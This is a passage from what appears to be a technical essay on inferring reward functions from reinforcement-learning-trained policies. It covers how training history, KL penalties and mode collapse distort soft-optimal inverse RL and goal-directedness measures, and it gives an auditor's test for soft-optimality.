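| Plain gradient, wrong answer at 1% | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.23 |
| Plain gradient, wrong answer at 0.1% | 97% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.34 |

The true difference is zero in every row. A soft-optimal policy would give the two correct answers equal probability.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) states that with a small enough entropy weight τ, the soft-optimal policy is uniform over correct answers and gives wrong answers no probability. The second claim is only approximately true, because each wrong answer still has exp(−1/τ) times the probability of a correct one. But the paper is right that ordinary reward maximization doesn't determine the odds between correct answers, so those odds depend on the training process.

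When rewards are equal, the natural gradient leaves the odds between correct answers unchanged. This is a counterexample to Sinha and colleagues' argument that collapse onto one outcome is inevitable, whatever the optimization algorithm. The plain gradient does widen the odds when rewards are equal, but more and more slowly, because the advantage of a correct answer equals the probability of a wrong one, which shrinks during training. Sinha and colleagues say instead that the odds grow exponentially.

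Chance also affects the outcome when the algorithm learns from samples. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) considers a case with several equally good actions and one bad one. It proves that if the step size is small enough, both a basic policy gradient and a simplified GRPO will, with probability 1, end up with all the policy's probability on one good action, but the theorem doesn't determine which one.

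### A reference policy preserves the starting odds

A penalty for leaving a reference policy stops this collapse, but it makes the starting preferences a permanent part of the policy. The optimum for a penalty of weight β on whole answers is the reference probability times exp(r/β), divided by a constant. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, write it as log-odds:

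log [π(a)/π(b)] = log [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] + (r(a) − r(b))/β

When the rewards are equal, the last term is zero and the reference odds remain, whatever the value of β. With the starting policy above as the reference and β = 1, the optimal probabilities are 69% and 23% for the correct answers and 8% for the wrong one. With β = 0.1, the correct answers have 75% and 25%, and the wrong answer has almost zero probability. Both policies keep the 3 to 1 odds between the correct answers. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* proves that training with the basic policy gradient and this penalty also converges to a policy that keeps the starting odds among the best actions.

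The two terms can also favour different answers. In one simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, a policy could reach two groups of good answers, with rewards of 0.75 and 1. The reference policy made an answer in the lower-reward group about 6.7 times as likely as one in the higher-reward group. The formula predicts that the preference switches to the higher-reward group when β falls below 0.132, and the trained policies switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. All these runs used the same reward and reference policy, so the switch came from the penalty weight alone.

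Wang and colleagues describe the penalty as an extra reward of β log π_ref combined with an entropy bonus. An observer who ignores the reference policy will therefore infer the task reward plus β log π_ref. This extra term can reflect values, since if the reference was soft-optimal for an earlier reward at the same temperature, the new policy is soft-optimal for the sum of the two rewards. If the reference is a language model trained to predict text, its odds may instead reflect how common a phrase is.

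### When dividing by the reference works

If the policy has reached this optimum, dividing its probabilities by the reference probabilities removes the starting preferences. The reward is then β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt. IR³, the method for recovering rewards from models trained on human feedback, is based on this formula.

The formula also infers a reward from a policy whose training stopped too early. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) shows that every policy is the unique optimum for the reward the formula assigns to it, provided the policy and the reference give positive probability to the same answers. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the inferred reward is the one used in training.

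When the plain-gradient policy from the table gives the wrong answer a probability of 1%, the log ratios of its probabilities to the starting probabilities are about 0.41 and −0.84 for the two correct answers and −3.00 for the wrong one. The correct answers earned the same reward, but the formula separates them by 1.25. That gap is more than a third of the 3.40 gap between the likelier correct answer and the wrong one, and changing β would scale both gaps by the same factor.

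The exact natural gradient is an exception. It multiplies the probabilities of both correct answers by the same factor at every step, so dividing the trained probabilities by the starting ones gives the right reward differences, apart from their scale, even if training stops early.

Training runs often stop far from the optimum because β is so small. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common value. At the optimum for β = 0.001, the log-odds of a correct answer against a wrong one would be 1,000 higher than at the start, but a natural-gradient run with ηT = 50 would raise them by only 50.

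A model may also be unable to represent the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained bigram models, which choose each token using only the previous one, starting from eight random base models. In every case, nearly all outputs became valid, but entropy fell towards zero and the policy ended far from the target distribution. Other bigram models would have been much closer to the target.

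The direction of the penalty matters too. The usual penalty averages log(π/π_ref) over the trained policy's own answers. A *forward KL* penalty averages log(π_ref/π) over the reference policy's answers, and GX-Chen and colleagues derive a different optimum for it:

π(a) = β π_ref(a) / (Λ − r(a))

The constant Λ is larger than any reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. The delivery robot's doors A, B and C pay 1, 0.9 and 0. With a uniform reference and β = 0.1, their probabilities are 74%, 23% and 3%. An observer using the exponential formula would conclude that door C pays 0.31 less than door A, when it actually pays 1 less. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO's original penalty may have estimated the forward KL by accident.

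### Runs with the same reward and different randomness

Experiments that keep the reward fixed and vary something else show how much training history matters. Lochab and colleagues used GRPO to train a small softmax policy over 20 possible outputs, three of which were correct. They trained for 300 steps from each of three starting policies, using five random seeds per policy.

| Starting odds of the correct outputs | Runs won by each output |
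|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 3, 1, 1 |
| 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 | 5, 0, 0 |
| 4 : 2 : 1 | 5, 0, 0 |

When training started from the uniform policy, chance determined which correct output won. From the other two starting policies, the output that was initially most likely won every time. All three outputs had the same reward, but someone who saw five runs agree could reasonably think the winner's was higher. Agreement between seeds is therefore weak evidence of a higher reward unless the starting policies also differ.

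How random the policy was after training also depended on how uneven it was at the start. Lochab and colleagues found that after 300 steps, the entropy among the correct outputs was 32% of its maximum for the mildly uneven start and 16% for the more uneven one.

Sinha and colleagues found a similar collapse in a multi-step task. Their agent moved through a grid and could stop at any point to collect a reward. In the two-dimensional version, four regions shared the highest reward, but GRPO put most of the probability on one, even with an entropy bonus.

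**Stopping time.** Different checkpoints of one run share the reward, the starting point and the seed, but they can differ greatly in randomness. In one of Lochab and colleagues' runs that started at 4:2:1, the most likely correct output's share of the probability of all correct outputs rose from 57% to nearly 100%. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that without a reference penalty, the diversity of a model's outputs kept declining as training continued. With a penalty, the model stayed closer to the base model and kept some of its diversity, but its training accuracy was lower.

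An answer with a probability of 0.1% appears in less than 1% of groups of eight samples. Until the model samples it, the answer gets no credit for being correct, and updates that favour other correct answers reduce its probability further. Lochab and colleagues call this loss irreversible, which is a little too strong because a softmax probability never reaches zero. A very low probability can therefore mean either that an answer scored badly when sampled or that the model rarely sampled it.

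**Penalty weight.** *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on several tasks, using reference penalties with weights from 0.001 to 0.3. On the PantryPlan task, the paper's diversity score was 0.91 before training and 0.93 after training with the strongest penalty. A model trained with another method, which rehearses correct solutions found earlier in training, ended at 0.56. The two models solved a similar share of problems within eight attempts (82.5% and 79.7%), so their difference in diversity is weak evidence of how well each had learned the task.

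The same penalty did much worse on a task called MathIR. It kept more diversity than rehearsal, with a score of 0.10 against 0.04, but the model solved only 21% of problems within eight attempts, compared with 82% under rehearsal. A strong penalty can keep the starting randomness but limit how well the model learns the task.

The remaining randomness depends partly on the training algorithm. Lochab and colleagues changed GRPO to give rarer correct answers more credit without changing the total credit for correct answers. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, average pass@64 on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 81.9% to 84.5%, while average accuracy on a single attempt fell from 47.1% to 45.0%. Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by the frequency of the outcome, which in theory makes probabilities proportional to rewards. Doors with rewards of 1 and 0.9 would have probabilities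 of 53% and 47%, whereas a soft-optimal policy at τ = 0.1 would choose them 73% and 27% of the time.

The randomness left after training also depends on clipping thresholds. Park and colleagues' 15 settings left models with very different entropies but similar accuracy, and clipping could raise or lower entropy even with random rewards. Committal behaviour, in which a few early samples can lock a policy into a worse action, also affects the remaining randomness.

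Some settings have no visible effect. Lochab and colleagues also tried four entropy coefficients between 0.0005 and 0.005, and average pass@64 stayed between 80.3% and 82.0%, with no clear trend. Pass@64 measures how many problems the model solves at least once in 64 attempts, so it could miss differences in the relative probabilities of correct answers.

### When probabilities do carry information about values

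The final probabilities still carry some information about reward. In all the examples with right and wrong answers, training made the wrong answers rare. The close match between reconstructed and true rewards in IR³ also suggests that real language models can retain a good deal of information about which responses received higher rewards.

In a one-step problem with exact gradients and small steps, if action b starts training less likely than action a and ends up more likely, b must have the higher reward. To overtake a, b first has to reach the same probability, and from there only a higher reward can move it ahead. This holds for both the plain and the natural gradient. It also explains why both rank all actions correctly from a uniform start, since a worse action can never overtake a better one.

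If the ranking hasn't changed, we need to know whether training had enough time to change it. Under the natural gradient, a better action overtakes a worse one when

ηT × (reward difference) > starting log-odds against the better action

If the odds against it are 3 to 1, this takes an ηT of about 1.1 when the reward difference is 1, and about 11 when it is 0.1. Large reward differences therefore show in the policy early, while small ones can be outweighed by the starting preferences for most of a run. The plain gradient can take much longer because it changes the probabilities of unlikely actions slowly, as in the slower of the two runs that Mei and colleagues compared.

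A large fall in probability is also good evidence if the policy tried the action often. An answer that falls from 20% to 0.1% over thousands of samples probably received less reward than its alternatives. The evidence is weaker if some alternatives were equally good, because the plain gradient can also remove most of a correct answer's probability. In the table, the second correct answer starts at 20%, like the wrong answer, and has fallen to 3% by the time the wrong answer reaches 0.1%.

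When a task involves several decisions, both kinds of evidence concern the values of actions under the policies the agent had during training. In the Left-or-Right example, the agent first came to prefer Right because it hadn't yet learned what to do after going Left. That preference was correct for the agent at the time, but it had nothing to do with which route a perfect agent would take.

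## What goes wrong when a soft-optimal model is fitted to a PPO policy?

A soft-optimal model can fit a PPO policy perfectly and still give the wrong reward function, because any policy that gives every action some probability is soft-optimal for some reward. Any influence on the policy that the model leaves out, such as the length of training or the starting policy, distorts the inferred reward or the fitted temperature.

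### The likelihood and its temperature

Maximum-entropy IRL looks for the reward function R that makes the observed actions most probable. For recorded pairs of states and actions, it maximizes the log-likelihood

ℓ(R) = Σ log π_R(a|s) = (1/τ) Σ [Q_R(s,a) − V_R(s)]

where Q_R and V_R are the soft values that solve the soft Bellman equations for R. In the general form that Belomestny and colleagues describe, the observer also subtracts a penalty that favours, for example, smooth or sparse rewards.

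Only the ratio R/τ affects the policy, so an observer can either fix the temperature and fit the reward's scale, or fix the scale and fit the temperature.

If the observer knows the rewards and fits only the temperature, the likelihood is highest when the model's expected return equals the average return in the data. At the two junctions from the previous section, the doors differ in reward by 0.1 and 1, and training with the plain gradient produced log-odds of 2.69 and 5.24. If the robot visits both junctions equally often, the best-fitting temperature is about 0.049. At the first junction, the model predicts that the robot will take the worse door on 12% of visits, but the robot takes it on 6%. At the second, the model predicts one mistake in several hundred million visits, but the robot makes one in 190.

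This robot's training had no entropy term, so the fitted temperature of 0.049 doesn't correspond to anything in its objective. It is a compromise between the two temperatures that would fit the two states separately.

### An imaginary bonus for going right

In the original Left-or-Right example, every route gives a reward of 1, and a policy at the resting point of the one-step bonus goes Left half the time. In a soft-optimal model, equal probabilities imply equal soft values. The soft value of Left includes τ log 4 for the free choice that follows, so the model fits this behaviour only if the reward for Right is higher than the reward for each route on the left by τ log 4, which is 0.14 at τ = 0.1 and 1.39 at τ = 1.

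The usual ambiguity in the inferred reward doesn't remove this error, because without discounting, the function f adds the same amount to every route from start to end. In a deterministic task like this one, the model infers a total reward for each route equal to τ times the logarithm of the route's probability, plus a constant. Right has a probability of one half and each route on the left has a probability of one eighth, so their inferred total rewards differ by τ log 4.

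More data makes the observer more confident in the wrong answer. Suppose the agent goes Left 50 times and Right 50 times. Under the soft-optimal model, the reward with the imaginary bonus makes these choices about five billion times as likely as the true reward does. Refitting the temperature doesn't help, because the true reward predicts 80% Left at every temperature.

In the earlier variant where ten such choices follow Left, the imaginary bonus for Right would be 10τ log 4, or about 14τ. Likewise, a longer answer from a language model tends to look less rewarding than a shorter one that earned the same reward, because its probability is a product of more factors.

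### Policies that are almost deterministic

As a policy becomes more certain, its behaviour gives less information about the size of reward differences. Suppose the delivery robot has only doors A and B and chooses A on all of 1,000 visits. The likelihood keeps rising as the inferred difference between the doors grows, so it has no maximum. If the robot had chosen B on one of those visits, the estimated log-odds of choosing A would be 6.9, and if it had chosen B on three, they would be 5.8.

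A Bayesian observer gets a finite answer, but it depends largely on the prior. With τ = 0.1 and a normal prior centered on zero for the reward difference, the average inferred difference after 1,000 visits to A is about 1.3 if the prior's standard deviation is 1, and about 8.5 if it is 10. The data rule out small differences but barely limit how large the difference could be. If the true difference is 0.1 and the robot nearly always chooses A because it trained for a long time, both estimates are far too high.

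Reading the probabilities directly from the network removes the sampling noise, but without an entropy bonus the log-odds still depend on how long training ran.

Belomestny and colleagues prove bounds on the error of the inferred reward when the soft-optimal model is correct. They assume that every candidate policy gives each action at least some minimum probability, and the bounds get looser as this minimum shrinks. They also weight errors by how often the policy takes each action, so the average error can be small even when the reward is badly wrong for an action that the policy has almost stopped taking. For example, an error of 5 in the reward of an action taken once in 10,000 steps adds only 0.0025 to the average squared error.

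### How much misspecification the theory tolerates

Two papers by Skalse and Abate on the effects of a wrong behavioural model seem contradictory at first. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* finds the Boltzmann-rational model fairly robust, while *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) finds that tiny departures from the assumed model can cause very large errors.

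The 2022 paper uses two standards for a correct inference. The weaker standard requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stronger one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

The Boltzmann-rational model meets the weaker standard for a wide range of agents. It does so as long as the agent gives every action some probability and its most likely actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones, whatever the sizes of the probabilities. To meet the stronger standard, the Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal models can be wrong only about the agent's temperature. A model that assumes the agent is optimal must be exactly right to meet either standard.

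PPO policies can violate even the weaker condition. In the changed Left-or-Right example, the one-step bonus produces a policy that slightly prefers Right, although an agent that acted well later would go Left. If a language model gives two equally good answers probabilities of 75% and 25%, an observer will wrongly conclude that the second answer is worse.

The two junctions meet the weaker condition, since the better door is more likely to be chosen at both, but they fail the stronger one. At τ = 0.1, the inferred reward differences are 0.27 and 0.52 instead of 0.1 and 1. These errors can reverse the ranking of two robots. Suppose one robot always takes the worse door at the first junction, and another takes the worse door on a fifth of its visits to the second junction. If both junctions are visited equally often, the true losses are 0.1 and 0.2, so the first robot does better. The inferred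 losses are 0.27 and 0.10, so the second robot appears to do better. The ranking is wrong because the temperature differs between states, and a single wrong temperature would not have caused this mistake.

In the 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions. It is 0 if they rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. A small distance between the true and inferred rewards limits how much true reward someone can lose by optimizing the inferred one. They prove that for any behavioural model in which the policy depends continuously on the reward, a limit on how far a policy departs from the model, however tight, can't guarantee that this distance is below 1. The result covers the Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal models.

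Nearly identical soft-optimal policies can come from reward functions that rank the actions in opposite orders. Suppose an agent chooses between two doors, A and B, with τ = 0.1. If A's reward is 0.001 higher than B's, the soft-optimal policy chooses A 50.25% of the time, and if A's reward is 0.001 lower, 49.75%. Requiring reward functions to have some minimum size doesn't solve the problem in longer tasks, because a large reward function can consist mostly of terms that cancel out over an episode.

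Both papers can be right because they allow different departures from soft optimality. The weaker 2022 standard allows large changes in the probabilities as long as the most likely actions stay the same. The 2024 theorem allows only small changes, but these may change which action is most likely. Suppose the probability of choosing door A falls by one percentage point. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the inferred difference at τ = 0.1 drops from 1 to 0.46, and the ranking is still correct. If A's reward is only 0.001 higher, the same change reverses the ranking.

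The 2024 results also concern the worst case, in which a single bad pair of reward functions can break a guarantee. Skalse and Abate note that errors may be small with high probability if the true reward comes from a restricted set. In their longer paper, they cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors but more accurate models reduced them. Improving the model is therefore worthwhile even without a worst-case guarantee.

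A small error in the assumed discount factor can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose an agent can reach its goal directly or by a two-step detour, and we add 99 to the reward for the detour's first step and subtract 100 from the second. With a discount factor of 0.99, the changes cancel exactly, so an observer who assumes 0.99 can't distinguish the old reward from the new one. But if the agent's discount factor is 0.98, the new reward makes the detour worth 1 more. Scaling up both changes increases that difference without limit. An auditor can look up PPO's discount factor in the training code, but has to guess it if they see only the behaviour.

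### Measuring goal-directedness

An observer may also want to know how strongly a policy pursues a goal at all. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), which measures how well a soft-optimal policy predicts the observed one. Instead of fixing the temperature, they search over β = 1/τ for the best prediction:

MEG(π) = max_β E_π Σ [log π_β(a|s) − log(1/n)]

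Here π_β is the soft-optimal policy for a given reward, n is the number of actions, and the sum runs over all decisions. The second term subtracts the score a uniform guess would get. β can be negative, so a policy that consistently avoids reward also gets a high score.

In the paper's example, a mouse gets 1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best β is log 2 and the score is 0.19. If it always goes towards the cheese, the score is log 2, or 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two actions. Multiplying the reward by a constant doesn't change the score, because the best β changes to compensate.

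When the reward is known and each episode has a fixed number of decisions, the soft values along an episode cancel except at the start. The expected log-probability then becomes

E_π Σ log π_β(a|s) = β [J(π) − V_β(start)]

where J(π) is the policy's expected return and V_β is the soft value. The policy enters only through its return. A PPO policy and a soft-optimal policy with the same return therefore get the same score, however different their probabilities are.

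Training history still affects the score by changing the return. For the doors with rewards 1 and 0.9, a natural-gradient policy scores 0.11 at ηT = 10 and 0.65 at ηT = 50, where η is the step size and T is the number of steps. The policy chooses the higher-reward door more consistently after the longer run, so the higher score is a reasonable description of its behaviour. It doesn't mean that the policy has a different goal or that the reward was larger.

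The score also does not measure how a policy divides its probability between equally good actions. The plain-gradient policy from the previous section ends with 97% on one correct answer, about 3% on another and 0.1% on a wrong one. It scores 0.40, the same as a policy that splits the 99.9% evenly between the two correct answers. The plain-gradient policy's entropy is 0.96 below the maximum of log 3, and the known reward accounts for 0.40 of that difference. The remaining 0.56 is the KL divergence from the best-fitting soft-optimal policy, and here it comes entirely from training history. Reporting this divergence next to the score would show how much of a policy's certainty the reward does not explain.

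If the reward is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search over a class of reward functions and take the highest score. If the class includes functions that assign different rewards to the two correct answers, the collapsed policy scores 0.96 and the even policy 0.40. The collapse then looks like a preference for the first answer, although both answers earned the same reward.

One of their experiments shows a similar effect. In a 4-by-10 grid world, they enlarged the region that counted as the goal and computed optimal policies. The score for the true reward fell, because an easier task is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. The score with an unknown reward stayed higher, because the policies went to the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal predicted this better than the true one. In another experiment, both scores fell towards zero as they made more of the actions random.

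MacDermott and colleagues caution against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text. With a flexible enough class of reward functions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score. They suggest measuring goal-directedness towards other variables, such as the states that the model's actions lead to.

### Attempts on language models

Some methods do not assume an exponential link between reward and probability. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used *max-margin IRL*, which looks for a reward function that scores good outputs higher than bad ones by some margin. They used PPO, with a penalty for diverging from the original model, to train two small language models (70 and 410 million parameters) to write less toxic text. They then treated the trained models' outputs as good examples and the original models' outputs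 as bad ones, and inferred a reward that was a linear function of a language model's internal representation of the text.

This method needs no temperature, but it assumes that the trained model's outputs are better and that the representation contains the features that matter. The inferred rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. When Joselowitz and colleagues trained new models on these rewards, toxicity fell about as much as with the original reward.

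The sizes of the rewards were much less certain. Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward function after each of 60 passes through the data. Eight of these functions classified text similarly well but gave toxic and non-toxic sentences rewards of different sizes. All eight came from one model trained with one reward, so the variety suggests that the model's behaviour doesn't determine the sizes. Joselowitz and colleagues instead regard the variety as useful, because each version could reflect a different human preference.

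It is also unclear how much the method learned from the model's behaviour. In a smaller demonstration, Joselowitz and colleagues used only the trained model's non-toxic outputs and the original model's toxic ones. Selecting the examples by toxicity already reveals most of the reward that IRL is meant to recover. A stricter test would use unfiltered outputs and a reward unknown to the researchers running IRL.

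Bayesian methods try to express the uncertainty directly. Bou and colleagues start from a normal prior in which no feature of the text matters more than any other, and approximate the posterior distribution over the reward's weights. A wide posterior means many rewards fit the data. They then check whether this uncertainty is trustworthy. *X-KD* (2026), a paper on training one language model to learn from another, describes a related method that fits a distribution over rewards together with a Q-value network, and links the two through the difference between successive Q-values.

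A posterior measures uncertainty about the reward only if the behavioural model is right. In the Left-or-Right example, the posterior would narrow with every episode and settle on the imaginary bonus. Its width is therefore useful for finding ambiguity, but not for detecting that the agent was never soft-optimal.

The most direct use of the soft-optimal formula is in Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*. They apply it to *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example answers without any reward. With a temperature of 1 and no discounting, the soft Bellman equations give

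log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s)

All the V terms except the one at the start cancel over a whole answer, so they don't change which policy is best. Li and colleagues therefore use the log-probability of each token as its reward.

This reward favours short answers when used alone, because every additional token adds a negative log-probability. The same effect made Right look better than Left. To correct for it, Li and colleagues subtract the log-probability that a checkpoint from halfway through fine-tuning gave the same token. The difference measures how much the second half of fine-tuning raised or lowered the token's probability.

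They then trained four models further on this reward. On AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, a language model judge preferred the resulting models' answers to those of the fine-tuned models in 57% to 67% of comparisons, compared with 45% to 51% without the subtraction. The corrected reward also identified a wrong digit that they had inserted into the solution of a math problem.

These results show that differences in log-probability can be a useful training signal, but not that the models were soft-optimal for a goal, since the formula assigns a reward to any policy. Li and colleagues also prove that the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the difference between the model's behaviour and the examples. The proof assumes a strongly convex penalty on rewards and a perfect match with the examples at the optimum. Together, these assumptions make the target reward the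 one with the smallest penalty, whatever the examples contain. The theorem therefore doesn't answer Skalse and Abate, because it doesn't guarantee that the inferred reward is close to anyone's true reward.

None of these models was trained with PPO. For a PPO-trained model, the same subtraction would give roughly the sum of the advantages between two checkpoints if training resembled a natural gradient. This would show what training reinforced during that period.

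### How to check whether a policy is soft-optimal

Before using a soft-optimal model, an auditor can test it on a known reward or on a candidate reward chosen in advance. The test compares the policy's log-odds with separately estimated action values.

1. Choose a varied set of states and two actions in each. Read the log-odds of the actions from the network, and subtract the reference policy's log-odds if training penalized departures from it.
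2. Force each action in turn, let the policy continue as usual, and average the returns over many such rollouts. The difference between the averages estimates ΔQ, the difference in ordinary Q-values. Record the entropy of the later steps as well, to estimate ΔF, the difference in later entropy.
3. Fit the equation log-odds = ΔQ/τ + cΔF across the states. A soft-optimal policy has c = 1, and a policy at the resting point of the one-step bonus has c = 0. If a reference penalty was part of the return, use minus the later KL divergence in place of later entropy.
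4. Check whether one value of 1/τ, the slope, fits all states, including states that played no part in the fit.
5. Repeat the test at several checkpoints, and with different random seeds and starting policies.

The table applies this to the two junctions and the original Left-or-Right choice. The first two policies have τ = 0.2. The other two started from uniform probabilities and were trained without an entropy bonus. The natural gradient uses ηT = 5, and for the plain gradient, ηT times the visit frequency is 100 at both junctions.

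| | First junction | Second junction | Left or Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ΔQ | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| ΔF | 0 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Log-odds, soft-optimal | 0.5 | 5 | 1.39 |
| Log-odds, one-step bonus at rest | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |
| Log-odds, natural gradient | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |
| Log-odds, plain gradient | 2.69 | 5.24 | 0 |

The plain-gradient policy has a slope of 27 at the first junction and 5 at the second, while the other three policies have a slope of 5 at both. The junctions therefore identify the plain-gradient policy but can't distinguish the other three. The Left-or-Right choice separates the soft-optimal policy from the rest, because only that policy responds to later entropy. A test that uses only single decisions would miss this difference.

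The natural-gradient policy and the one-step policy are still identical, so the auditor needs a later checkpoint to distinguish them. If training runs twice as long, the natural-gradient policy's log-odds at the junctions double to 1 and 10, while those of the one-step policy, which is at rest, don't change. The plain-gradient policy's log-odds rise to 3.5 and 6.0. A slope that keeps rising measures the length of training, so the auditor shouldn't interpret it as a temperature.

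Comparing runs with different seeds and starting policies helps when two actions have the same estimated value. If one run gives the first action higher probability and another run gives the second higher probability, the difference comes from the runs' training history.

Estimating the values can take many rollouts. If returns have a standard deviation of 0.5, as they do when a model is right half the time, measuring a difference of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.02 takes 1,250 rollouts for each action. A difference of 1 needs only about 13 for the same relative accuracy. Noise in the estimated values also flattens the fitted line. If the noise has the same variance as the true differences, the slope is about half as large as it should be, so the auditor has to correct for this before comparing slopes.

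Another limit is that the test can only rule out soft-optimality for a particular reward, so a policy that fails may still be soft-optimal for a different one. Fitting the reward to the same log-odds would make the test uninformative, because some reward always fits.

### Alternatives to the soft-optimal model

A ranking-only likelihood uses less of the data but makes a weaker assumption. It depends only on whether the policy's most likely action in each state is the best one under the candidate reward, with a certain rate of exceptions allowed, and not on the size of the log-odds. The 2022 result supports this approach, since the weaker standard depends only on which actions are most likely. At the two junctions, the ranking-only likelihood gives the correct answer for all four policies in the table.

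MacDermott and colleagues mention a similar method by Orseau and colleagues (2018), which assumes that an agent acts at random some fraction of the time and otherwise takes the best action. That model also doesn't capture differences in probability among the worse actions.

Ranking-only methods can't measure how much reward an agent would give up in one place to gain it in another. They also turn ties into preferences, so an observer would still rank one of two equally good correct answers above the other. Ignoring states where the log-odds are small or close to those of the starting policy would remove some of these false preferences, but it would also discard real, small differences in value.

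A model of the training process can recover more than a soft-optimal model can. The previous section's formula for the plain gradient, x + sinh x, converts log-odds of 2.69 and 5.24 to 10 and 100. An observer who knows that the robot visited both junctions equally often therefore recovers the correct ratio of 1 to 10, while the soft-optimal model gives 1 to 2.

But a wrong model of training can be just as misleading. If the log-odds of 0.5 and 5 came from a natural gradient and the observer assumed a plain gradient, they would infer a ratio of 1 to 78. Neither gradient formula describes real PPO exactly.

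One could also learn the behavioural model from data, and Skalse and Abate's longer paper describes two attempts. Shah and colleagues (2019) learned the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps and ran into considerable practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that learning both at once from the same data always allows degenerate solutions if the learner prefers the simplest combination of the two.

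With AI systems, the auditor can train similar models on known rewards and measure how log-odds relate to values for that architecture, algorithm and length of training. The auditor could then apply this relationship to the system with the unknown reward, instead of inferring both the relationship and the reward from the same behaviour. This works only as far as the two training processes are alike, and the differences between plain and natural gradients show how much the algorithm alone can matter.
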